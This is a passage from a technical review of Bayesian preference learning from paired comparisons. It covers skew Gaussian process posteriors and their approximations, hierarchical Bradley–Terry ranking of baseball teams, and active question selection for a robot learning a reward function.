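This result follows from the formulas for the mode and the precision. At the mode, z = d/(√2σ) satisfies σ²z = r(z), where r(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z) as before. As the noise shrinks, z grows slowly, from 2.6 at √2σ = 0.1 to 3.9 at √2σ = 0.01, so the mode d = √2σz falls from 0.26 to 0.04. The comparison adds about z²/2 to the precision, so the standard deviation also falls, but only from 0.50 to 0.35. The mean divided by the standard deviation therefore tends to zero, and the probability below zero tends to one half.

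EP's error is smaller. EP matches the half bell curve's mean, 2/√π = 1.13, and its standard deviation, 0.85. But a normal distribution with those values wrongly gives negative values a probability of Φ(−1.13/0.85), or 9.3 per cent. Changing the mean and variance can't remove this error completely, because every normal distribution with nonzero variance gives negative values some probability.

Benavoli and Azzimonti prove the general version of this limit. As σ goes to zero, the probit likelihood becomes a strict rule that each winner has the higher utility, and the posterior becomes the prior truncated to the region where all of these inequalities hold. They take this to justify using the probit model even when the answers are known to be consistent, but it does so only if the inference method can cope with small σ.

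Software that fixes σ at 1, such as BoTorch, can have the same problem, because consistent answers increase the fitted prior variance, which has the same effect as reducing σ.

### The cost to a search

Errors in the posterior matter most when they affect the choice of what to ask next. Benavoli and colleagues demonstrated this on the function cos(5x) + exp(−x²/2), which has its maximum at x = 0. They gave the exact method and the Laplace approximation the same seven error-free comparisons and the same kernel settings, so any difference came from the approximation. At x = 0.19, near the maximum, the Laplace approximation greatly underestimated the utility.

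They then ran four rounds of search, choosing each challenger by the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for its advantage over the best point so far. In the first round, both methods gave almost the same challenger. In the second, the exact posterior gave a point very close to the maximum, while the Laplace approximation gave one at the edge of the search range, and the two disagreed in the same way in the remaining rounds. The posteriors of these advantages had skewness as extreme as −1.3, compared with 1.0 for half a bell curve.

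The larger test used six standard functions with one to six inputs. Each search started with 10 random duels, had a budget of 100, and ran 20 times from different starting points. The exact posterior led to better points on all six functions with every acquisition function tested (a function that scores how useful a candidate query would be).

This is strong evidence against the Laplace approximation for searches with reliable answers, but the paper did not test EP. The exact method also used less computing time, but that result is hard to interpret because Benavoli and colleagues tuned the two methods' kernels with different search algorithms. They also drew 2,000 samples from both posteriors, although simple formulas exist for some of the quantities under the Laplace approximation.

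### EP against long sampling runs

In *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama (2023) needed a reference reliable enough to treat as the truth, so they drew samples from the exact posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which each sample is a random modification of the previous one. They discarded the first 1,000 samples and kept 10,000, spaced ten steps apart. They fitted all the methods to 50 random duels on test functions with two, four and six inputs, with the noise variance σ² set to 0.0001.

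The Laplace approximation was poor throughout. EP was very accurate for the mean and credible interval of any single utility, but less accurate for duel probabilities. In one illustration, EP considerably overstated the chance that an option was worse than one it had already beaten. Across many pairs, its errors were largest where the true probability was close to 0 or 1. EP also ranked the pairs incorrectly by duel probability, so an acquisition function based on these probabilities could select a different question than it would with the exact posterior.

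The noise-free example shows that EP can approximate each option's utility well but still misrepresent the difference between them. The posterior for f(v) alone has a skewness of only 0.14, so a bell curve fits it well, but the difference f(v) − f(u) has a skewness of 1.0. The utility f(v) is half this difference plus half the sum of the two utilities. The comparison gives no information about the sum, so the sum remains normal and hides most of the asymmetry. Checking a method on individual utilities, as a plot of a fitted curve with error bars does, can therefore miss the problem.

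Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga compared EP with the exact posterior in another 2021 paper. Takeno and colleagues object that those tests used unrealistically one-sided duels, in which every option in one interval lost and every option in another won. Such data make the posterior extremely lopsided, so a failure there doesn't show that EP fails in ordinary use. The objection is fair, and Takeno and colleagues avoid the problem by using random duels. But their noise setting is also extreme. If the prior variance is near 1, it corresponds to a person who would repeat more than 99 per cent of their answers, and the table above suggests that EP's errors would be much smaller for a less consistent person.

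### Faster sampling

Almost all the computation in sampling from the skew Gaussian process goes into drawing y from a truncated normal. Drawing from the untruncated normal until every entry is positive is impractical with more than a few comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues instead used linear elliptical slice sampling (lin-ess), which draws a new point from the untruncated normal and forms an ellipse through that point and the current one. It then computes which part of the ellipse satisfies all the constraints and moves to a random point on that part. The sampler never rejects a draw, but successive samples can be very similar.

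Takeno and colleagues recommend Gibbs sampling instead, an older method that redraws one margin at a time from its one-dimensional truncated distribution, given the current values of the others. On the four-input function, Gibbs sampling took 0.54 seconds, against 1.61 seconds for lin-ess, and its samples became independent much sooner. The ratio of times was about the same on the other two functions. They suspect that lin-ess would do better in problems with many more constraints than variables, but here the numbers are equal because each comparison contributes one margin and one constraint.

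They also don't need to draw r. Since f is normal once y is known, the mean of f given y has a formula, and averaging this over the draws of y gives the posterior mean with less random error. In the one-comparison example, a full sample of d has variance 1.15, while 2y/3 has variance 0.48, so the formula needs fewer than half as many samples for the same precision. The same method works for variances and duel probabilities.

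Both samplers still slow down as comparisons accumulate, because the matrix Γ has a row for each one, even if they all involve the same few options. For 1,000 comparisons among 20 options, the 2005 model needs only a 20 × 20 matrix, but Γ is 1,000 × 1,000. With m comparisons, factorising Γ takes time proportional to m³, and each Gibbs pass over the margins takes time proportional to m².

### The hallucination believer

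In an interactive search, a person waits while the computer prepares the next question. Averaging an acquisition function over 1,000 samples at every candidate point can make that wait too long. Takeno and colleagues propose a shortcut that uses only one sample per question, which they call the hallucination believer. Each round goes as follows:

1. Keep the winner of the last duel as the first option of the next one.
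2. Draw one set of positive margins y from the truncated normal distribution. This is the hallucination.
3. Treat these margins as if someone had measured them. The posterior then becomes an ordinary Gaussian process, with formulas for its mean and variance.
4. Choose the second option by maximising a standard acquisition function on this Gaussian process.
5. Ask the person to compare the two options, add the answer to the data and discard the hallucination.

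If the hallucinated margin in the one-comparison example is 1.5, the method treats d as having mean 1.0 and variance 0.67 for that round. Another round might use a margin of 0.4, giving a mean of 0.27 and the same variance. No single round uses the right posterior, but the margins are always drawn from the right distribution, so impossible cases never arise and the posterior's lopsidedness affects the choices across rounds.

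Thompson sampling, an older strategy, also uses one random draw, but it draws the whole utility function and picks the option where that function is highest. Takeno and colleagues argue that this adds too much randomness when there are many inputs, so the search asks about unpromising regions. The hallucination believer randomises only the margins and handles the remaining uncertainty with formulas. Acquisition functions designed for duels made it explore too much, so Takeno and colleagues recommend two standard ones, expected improvement and the upper confidence bound.

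They tested the method on 12 benchmark functions with 10 random starts each, measuring regret, which is how far the recommended option falls short of the best one. For a given number of duels, the hallucination believer generally did better than the methods based on the Laplace approximation or EP, and took similar computing time. It needed about as many duels as the methods that average over many exact samples, but much less computing time. Thompson sampling from the exact posterior did well on functions with few inputs but fell well behind on those with four and six. A search that combined the Laplace approximation with expected improvement did worst.

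The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the posterior. Three of the rival methods took the option with the highest estimated utility as the first in each duel, whereas the hallucination believer kept the last winner, and the acquisition functions also differed. Keeping the last winner also suits nearly error-free answers, because a person who answers wrongly once would replace the best option found so far with a worse one. The paper reports no trials with people and no theoretical bound on regret.

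### Thousands of options and users

None of these methods is practical for very large datasets. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, point out that for N data points, EP and the Laplace approximation both need time proportional to N³ and memory proportional to N², and that EP may fail to converge. One of their datasets contains 16,398 training comparisons, made by 1,442 people, of how convincing 1,052 arguments are. If each person has their own utility for each argument, the comparisons involve up to 32,796 utilities, two per comparison, and the covariance matrix of these utilities would have about a billion entries.

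Sparse methods reduce the matrix by introducing M inducing points, which are stand-in options whose utilities summarise the function. They then use the kernel to work out all the other utilities from these. The time falls from N³ to NM², which is 400 times less for 10,000 options and 500 inducing points. However, the model can't represent features of the utility function that fall between the inducing points.

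Variational inference turns the remaining calculation into an optimisation. It picks the distribution q from some convenient family, usually the normal distributions, that maximises the right-hand side of

ln(evidence) ≥ (average of ln Φ_m(Wf) under q) − KL(q, prior)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. The gap between the two sides is the divergence of q from the true posterior, so raising the bound improves the fit.

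The average is a sum with one term per comparison, so a random batch of comparisons, scaled up, is enough to estimate it. With batches of 200 out of 16,398, each sampled comparison counts 82 times. The version by Simpson and Gurevych first groups the options by their features and uses the group centres as inducing points. It then repeatedly draws a batch, computes the posterior that the scaled-up batch would imply, and moves the current estimate part of the way towards it, in steps that shrink over the run. The time and memory per step depend on the batch size and on M but not on the size of the dataset. The method also learns a distribution for the overall spread of the utilities instead of a single best value.

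Their crowd model gives person j the following utility for option x:

f(x, j) = t(x) + v₁(x)w₁(j) + … + v_C(x)w_C(j)

The function t is the consensus. Each v is a pattern of taste, such as a ranking of science fiction novels, and w(j) measures how strongly person j shares it. All these functions have Gaussian process priors, so the model can make predictions for new people and new options from their features. It can also separate disagreement from error. Its accuracy on a recommendation task was competitive with earlier methods that don't scale as well, and it improved on the best previous result for the arguments.

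Simpson and Gurevych's method is fast because it replaces the probit likelihood with a normal one, linearizes the probit function around the current estimate, and treats groups of unknowns as independent. The resulting posterior is again symmetric, so it represents lopsided differences poorly in the same way.

A variational method that keeps the exact Φ terms fails in a different way when answers are reliable. Its bound heavily penalises any probability on the impossible side, so in the one-comparison example the fitted normal moves away from zero and narrows as the noise falls. In the limit its mean is 1.41 and its variance is zero, whereas the true values are 1.13 and 0.73. The fitted normal identifies the correct winner but greatly understates the uncertainty about the margin.

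The evidence on accuracy has changed little since 2023. Benavoli and Azzimonti's 2026 tutorial states that sampling is more accurate than the Laplace, EP and variational approximations, but it cites Takeno and colleagues, who tested only the first two of these approximations. The tutorial samples the posterior with lin-ess, chooses the kernel settings with the Laplace approximation, and uses variational inference for a large set of film ratings.

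Takeno and colleagues also use the Laplace approximation to choose their kernel settings, having found its estimate of the evidence reasonable on a two-input function. In the one-comparison example with √2σ = 0.01, however, the estimate is 0.25 and the exact value is 0.50. Such an error does no harm if it is similar for all the kernels being compared, but it could distort a search that also adjusts the noise level.

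### Choosing a method

| Data and answers | Time available | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred comparisons, reliable answers | Minutes | Gibbs sampling from the skew Gaussian process |
| Up to a few hundred comparisons, reliable answers | A second or so per question | Hallucination believer |
| Many comparisons of the same few options, frequent contradictions | Any | EP, or Laplace if speed matters most |
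| Thousands of options or users | Any | Variational inference with inducing points |

The boundary of a few hundred is a judgement based on how computation grows; Benavoli and colleagues stopped at 100 duels. Contradictory answers make the posterior more symmetric. For example, if u and v have beaten each other once, the posterior for their difference is perfectly symmetric around zero. A normal approximation therefore introduces the least error on large, noisy datasets, so the exact method is most needed on smaller, more consistent ones, where it is still feasible.

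EP is probably good enough for ranking options by their average utility at any noise level. But if the answers are reliable, an application that depends on small probabilities, such as the chance that a new setting is worse than the current one, needs samples from the exact posterior. In such cases, a true risk of 0.2 per cent can appear as 9 per cent under EP and 46 per cent under the Laplace approximation.

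The comparison above assumes the probit likelihood. With the Bradley–Terry likelihood, the posterior is not a skew Gaussian process and has no comparable formula, so the choice is between the approximations and general-purpose MCMC.

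## Ranking baseball teams with a hierarchical Bayesian Bradley–Terry model

A Gaussian process shares information between options with similar features, but a sports league often provides only wins and losses. The usual model therefore gives each team its own latent utility, called its log-strength, and uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood. *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (Phelan and Whelan, 2017) applies a Bayesian version of this model to the league's 30 teams. It uses results from the whole league to estimate how much teams differ in strength, which limits how far a few results can move any one team's estimate.

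### An unbeaten team

Maximum likelihood gives an unbeaten team an infinite log-strength. If one team wins all three games against another, the estimate of θ, the winning team's probability of winning a game between them, is 1.

With a uniform prior on θ, the posterior density is proportional to the likelihood, θ³. The posterior mean is the integral of θ⁴ from zero to one divided by the integral of θ³ over the same range, which is (1/5)/(1/4) = 0.8. The probability that the winner is the better team is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.94.

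*Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) uses beta priors for the two-team case. A symmetric beta prior has a density proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(α−1), which is uniform when α = 1. It acts like α earlier wins and α earlier losses, so after w wins in n games, the posterior mean is (w + α)/(n + 2α).

Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, give a larger example from the 2002 NASCAR stock-car season, in which four drivers finished last in every race they entered. An earlier maximum-likelihood analysis had to leave those drivers out. Phelan and Whelan acknowledge that infinite estimates practically never occur over a full baseball season, so the case for a prior in baseball depends mostly on whether it makes the estimates more accurate.

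### Learning the spread of the league

A hierarchical model puts a prior on the parameters of its own prior. The baseball model has three levels, where f(i) is the log-strength of team i:

- τ, the spread of the league, has a gamma prior (a distribution over positive numbers).
- Given τ, each f(i) is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ.
- Given the log-strengths, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each result.

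To set the gamma prior for 2017, Phelan and Whelan fitted the 2016 results by maximum likelihood, centred the log-strengths on zero and took their root mean square, τ̂ = 0.262. The curvature of the log posterior gives this estimate a standard deviation of about τ̂/√(2N), or 0.034 for N = 30 teams. A gamma distribution with that mean and standard deviation has shape 2N = 60 and rate 60/τ̂. Phelan and Whelan print the rate as 60/τ̂², which is inconsistent with their derivation and would centre τ near 0.07. The published log-strengths are too far apart for so small a τ, so the error is probably only in the text.

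At τ = 0.262, a team one standard deviation above average beats an average team 57 per cent of the time. The estimates of τ for 2010 to 2016 ranged from 0.235 to 0.316. They are probably a little high, because maximum-likelihood estimates of team strength vary partly through luck. After 162 games, luck gives each log-strength a standard error of about 0.16, and removing that variation would reduce the 2016 spread to about 0.21.

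### How far the estimates shrink

For a given τ, the posterior mode satisfies

f(i) / τ² = (wins of team i) − (wins expected from the estimated log-strengths)

Under maximum likelihood, the right-hand side is zero. The hierarchical model pulls a strong team's estimate towards the average, so the team has won more games than its estimate predicts. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

A game between equal teams adds ¼ to the precision of a team's log-strength if the opponent's log-strength is known. The prior precision is 1/τ² = 14.6, so the prior has about as much weight as 58 such games.

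| Games played | Share of the maximum-likelihood estimate that remains |
|---|---|
| 12 | 17% |
| 54 | 48% |
| 162 | 74% |

Suppose a team has won 9 of its first 12 games against average opponents. Maximum likelihood gives it a log-strength of 1.10 and a 75 per cent chance of winning the next such game. The posterior mode gives 0.17 and 54 per cent.

### The 2017 season

Phelan and Whelan sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the log posterior to make long moves. They ranked the teams by posterior mean:

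| Team | Wins | Maximum-likelihood estimate (rank) | Posterior mean (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Dodgers | 104 | 0.50 (3) | 0.38 (1) |
| Cleveland | 102 | 0.52 (1) | 0.35 (2) |
| Houston | 101 | 0.51 (2) | 0.35 (3) |
| Washington | 97 | 0.26 (6) | 0.22 (4) |
| Boston | 93 | 0.33 (4) | 0.21 (5) |
| New York Yankees | 91 | 0.29 (5) | 0.18 (7) |

The order changes because both methods adjust a team's record for the strength of its opponents. Shrinkage moves the opponents' estimated strengths closer to average, so the adjustment is smaller and the ranking is closer to a plain count of wins. Phelan and Whelan present the closer match with the teams' records as an advantage. This is weak evidence, since a table of wins would match the records perfectly and a model is meant to correct for the schedule.

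Prediction is a better test. They fitted both methods to the games played up to a certain date and predicted each team's wins over the rest of the season. The table gives the average error in games:

| Fitted up to | Bayesian model | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 8.82 | 24.65 |
| 1 May | 7.31 | 12.49 |
| 1 June | 4.72 | 6.90 |
| 1 July | 4.04 | 4.17 |
| 15 August | 3.32 | 3.26 |
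| 15 September | 1.75 | 1.83 |

The averages for 2011 to 2017 show the same pattern, with a large advantage in spring that disappears during the summer.

The Bayesian model's advantage in April mostly reflects how badly maximum likelihood does with a dozen games. Predicting 81 wins for every team would have missed the final 2017 records by 9.5 games on average, so the Bayesian model's error of 8.8 over the remaining games is about what treating each game as a coin toss would give. The June result is more impressive because the Bayesian model did clearly better than coin tosses, which would have missed by roughly 6.3 games with about two-thirds of the season left. Maximum likelihood still did slightly worse than coin tosses. Phelan and Whelan accept that other methods could predict more accurately, since theirs uses only head-to-head records.

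### Choosing the prior

Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, credit Davidson and Solomon with the first Bayesian version of the model, in 1973. Davidson and Solomon used a conjugate prior, so the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior. Using this prior amounts to adding imaginary results between the real teams. In 1977, Leonard argued that such priors become hard to interpret once a model includes explanatory variables, and proposed normal priors on the log-strengths. Normal priors required approximations at the time, but MCMC has largely removed that difficulty.

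Whelan wanted a prior for rating systems, where favouring a team in advance would be unfair, and set four requirements:

1. Swapping two teams leaves the prior unchanged.
2. Swapping wins and losses leaves it unchanged.
3. The prior is a genuine probability distribution, with a total probability of one.
4. Removing a team leaves the prior for the other teams unchanged.

| Prior | Requirement it fails |
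|---|---|
| Flat over all log-strengths | Total probability of one |
| Dirichlet (a distribution over positive strengths that sum to one) | Swapping wins and losses |
| Davidson and Solomon's conjugate prior | Removing a team |
| Jeffreys (a prior derived from how informative the games are) | Removing a team |
| Independent normal distributions on log-strengths | None |
| Independent beta distributions on the chance of beating a standard opponent | None |

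The failures can affect predictions. Under the Jeffreys prior, two teams that play twice have a 25 per cent chance of winning one game each. Adding a third team that never plays lowers that chance to about 22 per cent.

The beta prior that meets all four requirements is equivalent to giving every team η wins and η losses against an imaginary opponent of log-strength zero. Matching the spread seen in baseball requires an η of about 30, or about 60 imaginary games per team, which agrees with the weight of 58 games found above. Phelan and Whelan chose the normal family because it has the highest entropy for a given mean and variance, and so adds the least information beyond them.

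The four requirements don't determine the spread, which can matter far more than the choice between these two families. Mattos and Ramos use a prior variance of 3 for the log-strengths in their analyses. The default standard deviation is 5 in the software that Seymour (2024) released as *speedyBBT*, according to its manual, *Efficient Bayesian Inference for the Bradley–Terry Model*. The table shows the posterior mean chance of another win after three wins in three games:

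| Prior | Chance of another win |
|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 1.00 |
| Normal log-strengths, standard deviation 5 | 0.96 |
| Normal log-strengths, variance 3 | 0.86 |
| Uniform win probability | 0.80 |
| Normal log-strengths, standard deviation 0.262 (baseball) | 0.55 |

A wide prior on team strengths is a strong assumption about how uneven the teams are. With a standard deviation of 5, the better team would win more than 99 per cent of its games in over half of all pairings, which is absurd for baseball. Learning the spread from data avoids having to guess it, but the model still assumes that strengths are normally distributed. *A Bayesian nonparametric approach for generalized Bradley-Terry models in random environment* relaxes this assumption by estimating the whole distribution of strengths.

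### Gibbs sampling with gamma variables

Gibbs sampling works well for the probit model but is awkward for the Bradley–Terry model because its likelihood divides by sums of strengths. Caron and Doucet remove these sums by adding latent variables.

Let s(i) = exp f(i) be the strength of team i, and picture each game as a race. Team i finishes after a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with rate s(i), team j does the same with rate s(j), and the faster team wins. Team i then wins with probability s(i)/(s(i) + s(j)), as the model requires. Whoever wins, the winning time z has density (s(i) + s(j)) exp(−(s(i) + s(j))z). If i wins, multiplying the probability of the result by this density gives

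s(i) × exp(−s(i)z) × exp(−s(j)z)

The sum in the denominator has cancelled, and each remaining factor involves only one team. A gamma prior with shape a and rate b on each strength therefore leads to another gamma distribution. The sampler works as follows:

1. Start with any positive strengths.
2. For each pair that has played n games, draw the total winning time Z from a gamma distribution with shape n and rate s(i) + s(j).
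3. For each team, draw a new strength from a gamma distribution with shape a plus its number of wins and rate b plus the sum of its Z values.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and discard the early draws.

If a = b = 1 in the two-team example and both strengths start at 1, Z comes from a gamma distribution with shape 3 and rate 2. If the draw is 1.5, the winner's new strength comes from a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 2.5, and the loser's comes from one with shape 1 and the same rate. These distributions have means of 1.6 and 0.4. The winner's share of the total strength averages 0.8, which is the posterior mean found earlier.

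Older samplers proposed new strengths and accepted or rejected them, so their speed depended on how well the proposals were designed. In simulated rankings of four competitors, one such sampler did poorly on small samples, whereas the Gibbs sampler worked well. Caron and Doucet also derive versions for home advantage, draws, team contests and races with many entrants.

In the NASCAR data, one driver entered a single race and came fourth. Maximum likelihood gave this driver a log-strength of 2.74, far above the 0.67 for Mark Martin, who drove in all 36 races and finished about 12th on average. The one-race driver's posterior mean was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.48, and Martin's was 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

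This convenience restricts the choice of prior. Independent gamma priors imply a Dirichlet distribution for the teams' shares of the total strength. That distribution fails Whelan's requirement about swapping wins and losses. The logarithm of a gamma variable has a longer tail on the low side, so this prior makes very weak teams more plausible than very strong ones. Options for normal priors include Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Seymour's package, which uses its own latent-variable method.

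### Is the posterior mode enough?

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the posterior mode is a regularized maximum-likelihood estimate, one with a penalty against extreme values. Under a normal prior, the penalty is the sum of the squared log-strengths divided by 2τ². Under the beta prior, the mode is the maximum-likelihood estimate after adding the imaginary games to the data. Someone who only wants a ranking could therefore choose a penalty by testing it on held-out games, without reference to priors.

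This is right about the mode when the spread is fixed, but the mode, unlike the full posterior, depends on the scale used to express the answer. After three wins in three games with a uniform prior on θ, the most probable value of θ is 1, the same as the maximum likelihood estimate. On the log-odds scale, the peak of the same posterior corresponds to θ = 0.8.

The joint mode is also an unreliable estimate of the spread, τ. With a flat prior on τ and every log-strength at zero, the prior density grows without limit as τ approaches zero, while the likelihood stays fixed. The mode is therefore at equal strengths for all teams, whatever the results. Sampling avoids this problem because the spike in density occupies a negligible volume.

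There is some evidence that averaging over the posterior also improves predictions. Caron and Doucet used a dataset of 65,053 chess games between 8,631 players, fitting 95 months of results and predicting the next five. Averaging gave a lower squared error than using the mode.

### Individual judges, order effects and covariates

People's preferences raise complications that baseball doesn't. Mattos and Ramos wrote bpcs, a package for the statistical language R, to handle several of them by adding terms to the log-strengths:

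- **Order effects:** a constant γ added to one position measures a bias towards, say, the image on the left.
- **Covariates:** an option's log-strength becomes a weighted sum of its features, with a normal prior on each weight.
- **Individual judges:** judge s gives option i the log-strength f(i) + U(i, s), where U is normal with mean zero and a spread learned from the data.
- **Characteristics of judges:** age or attitudes, for example, can shift the log-strength of each option by a different amount.

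Mattos and Ramos reanalysed three studies and compared models by WAIC, an estimate of the error in predicting new data. In one study, participants chose which of two images showed more moisture and saw each pair in both orders. The order effect, γ, was −0.001, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.054 to 0.056, so position changed an even choice by at most about 1.4 percentage points. This suggests that there was little bias to control, because a preference for the left side would produce a non-zero γ even when participants saw both orders. Mattos and Ramos conclude instead that showing both orders controlled the bias.

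Another study offered pairs of foods to 18 gorillas, chimpanzees and macaques. Adding individual preferences to the model lowered the WAIC for every species, for gorillas from 9,767 to 8,793. The individual effects had standard deviations of about 0.6 to 0.8 per food. Among chimpanzees, the average log-strength of the most popular food, grapes, was 1.05 above that of the least popular, turnips, which implies that roughly one chimpanzee in seven prefers turnips to grapes. A model with one utility per food would treat those animals' choices as mistakes.

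The remaining study asked 153 people how much control they wanted over medical decisions, and each person made ten comparisons between five roles. Adding people's beliefs about who controls their health to the model lowered the WAIC only from 1,423 to 1,379, while adding individual effects as well lowered it to 802. That larger drop does not show that the model would predict new patients' answers better, because the WAIC here estimates how well it would predict further answers from the same people.

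Most such analyses take minutes on a laptop, but Mattos and Ramos estimate that one with 7,035 images and about 120,000 comparisons might take several hours.

### Comparing machine learning algorithms

This kind of model can also rank machine learning algorithms. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, treats each dataset as a round of games, in which the more accurate of two algorithms wins. The log-strengths again have a normal prior with a learned spread. The main example compares five classification methods on 20 datasets.

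The model can also support a claim that two methods are equally good, which a non-significant result in a standard test can't. Wainer calls two algorithms practically equivalent if the chance that one beats the other is between 0.45 and 0.55, and admits that these limits are somewhat arbitrary. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, came first:

| XGBoost against | Mean chance of winning | Probability that XGBoost is better | Probability of practical equivalence |
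|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (a similar method) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Single decision tree | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When Wainer removed XGBoost's results on two datasets, LightGBM moved into first place. Even before that, the posterior probability that one ranked above the other was close to 50%.

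In the first two columns of numbers, the mean chance of winning predicts how often XGBoost will win on future datasets, and the probability of being better measures confidence that this chance exceeds one half. Wainer found that the model was less reliable at predicting how often an algorithm wins than at predicting which algorithm wins more often.

That confidence may still be too high. Wainer compared three algorithms on 20 datasets, first on their own and then as part of a group of 16. Adding the other 13 hardly changed the win probabilities but increased the model's confidence about which algorithm was better. Extra opponents provide indirect evidence, but all the comparisons use the same 20 datasets. If these happen to suit one algorithm, they inflate its results against every opponent. The likelihood treats those wins as independent, which is the problem of persistent errors that Benavoli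 and Azzimonti identified in the probit model.

The definition of a win also loses information, since a win by 0.525 to 0.524 in accuracy counts as much as a win by a large margin. Wainer proposes counting a difference as a tie if it is small relative to the variation between test splits.

### When few comparisons connect the options

Wainer tried other priors for the spread and found no difference in the results. That is unsurprising when every algorithm is compared with every other on most datasets. The prior matters much more when the comparison graph is sparse, meaning that few of the possible pairs have been compared directly.

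Baseball's two leagues have 15 teams each. If they never played each other, the results could not show which league was stronger, but the model would still rank all 30 teams together. At τ = 0.262, the prior gives the difference between the leagues' average log-strengths a standard deviation of only 0.10, and games within the leagues would not change that. If one league were much weaker, the ranking would be wrong and its error bars far too narrow. Maximum likelihood would expose the problem, because it has no unique solution when no games connect the leagues. Playing games between the leagues, or giving each league its own unknown average with a wide prior, would address the problem.

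According to Fang and colleagues, the theory for maximum likelihood is well developed when the compared pairs are selected at random. With n options, all the estimates become accurate as n grows if each option is compared with a number of others proportional to log n. Real comparison graphs are more uneven, with clusters and rarely compared options, and there is still no general theory for them. Well-developed methods for testing the effects of covariates are also missing.

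Some modern datasets are too sparse for separate log-strengths to be useful. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about chatbot answers, as having about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers. Each answer appears only once on average, so with independent priors almost every pair would be unconnected to the rest. Reward models for chatbots therefore learn one scoring function for all answers. Like a kernel, this function lets a comparison of two answers inform predictions about others.

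## Choosing the next question: a robot that learns a reward from comparisons

A machine that learns from a person's comparisons can choose which comparisons to ask for. It should choose them carefully, because each answer gives at most one bit of information and people tire of answering. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that does this. The robot learns a reward function, which is a latent utility over trajectories (complete movements, such as one golf shot). A person watches two trajectories and picks the better one, and the robot then updates its posterior and uses it to choose the next pair.

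Most earlier methods assumed a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of hand-picked features. With speed and angle as the features, a linear reward can favour harder shots or shots further to the left. A Gaussian process can also favour a moderate speed, which a linear reward can't.

### The loop

Let x be the features of a trajectory and f(x) its reward. The model is the one from 2005, with a Gaussian process prior on f and a probit likelihood. Each round goes as follows:

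1. The robot shows two trajectories, and the person picks one.
2. The robot adds the answer to the data and recomputes the posterior with the Laplace approximation.
3. For every candidate pair, it computes the posterior mean and variance of the difference in reward.
4. It turns these two numbers into a score, the expected information from asking about that pair.
5. It shows the pair with the highest score.

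When the questions run out, the robot performs the trajectory with the highest estimated reward.

The kernel differs slightly from the usual one. Bıyık and colleagues pick an arbitrary reference point r and fix its reward at zero, which gives

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ|x − x′|²) − exp(−θ|x − r|² − θ|x′ − r|²)

This is the squared exponential kernel conditioned on f(r) = 0. The condition fixes the arbitrary zero of the utility scale without restricting which preferences the model can represent.

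### How much an answer is worth

The value of a question is how much its answer is expected to reduce the entropy of f. Computing this directly would require a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate question, and the entropy of a whole function isn't well defined.

Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems by exchanging the roles of f and the answer. Bayes' rule can be written as

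P(f given answer) / P(f) = P(answer given f) / P(answer)

Taking logarithms and averaging over f and the answer turns the left-hand side into the expected drop in the entropy of f. The right-hand side becomes their measure of epistemic uncertainty, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

information = h(average of p) − average of h(p)

Here p is the probability of a given answer under one hypothesis about f, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The calculation requires only the current posterior.

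Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, and consider two questions:

| Predictions of the two hypotheses | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the predictions | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The answers to the two questions are equally unpredictable, but only the answer to the first helps distinguish the hypotheses. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. After either answer to the first question, one hypothesis has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the entropy of the hypotheses falls from 1 bit to 0.47.

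For a Gaussian process, let d be the difference in posterior means for a pair and s² the posterior variance of the difference. The approximation by Houlsby and colleagues then gives

information ≈ h( Φ( d / √(2σ² + s²) ) ) − √(c / (c + s²)) × exp( −d² / (2(c + s²)) ), with c = πσ² ln 2

In the earlier example with √2σ = 1, v had beaten u once, and w was similar to v but had not been compared with anything. The formula gives these values for the next question:

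| Pair | Entropy of the outcome | Average entropy if f were known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| v against u | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| w against u | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| v against w | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The least predictable contest, v against w, is worth the least, because most of the uncertainty about its answer is response noise.

The value of c printed in the 2020 paper is half as large as this, which is inconsistent with the paper's noise model. With the smaller value, a pair whose utilities are known exactly and differ by √2σ can still score 0.23 bits, although there is nothing to learn about them. The error may be only in the printed formula.

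The posterior that goes into the formula is a bigger concern. On a cancer-classification dataset, Houlsby and colleagues compared the questions chosen under each approximation with the best available question, using long sampling runs as the reference. The Laplace approximation lost about 42 per cent of the attainable information, EP lost 7.5 per cent, and their shortcut for the average entropy lost 0.16 per cent. Bıyık and colleagues know that EP is more accurate but use Laplace because it is faster.

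### Simulations and a game of mini-golf

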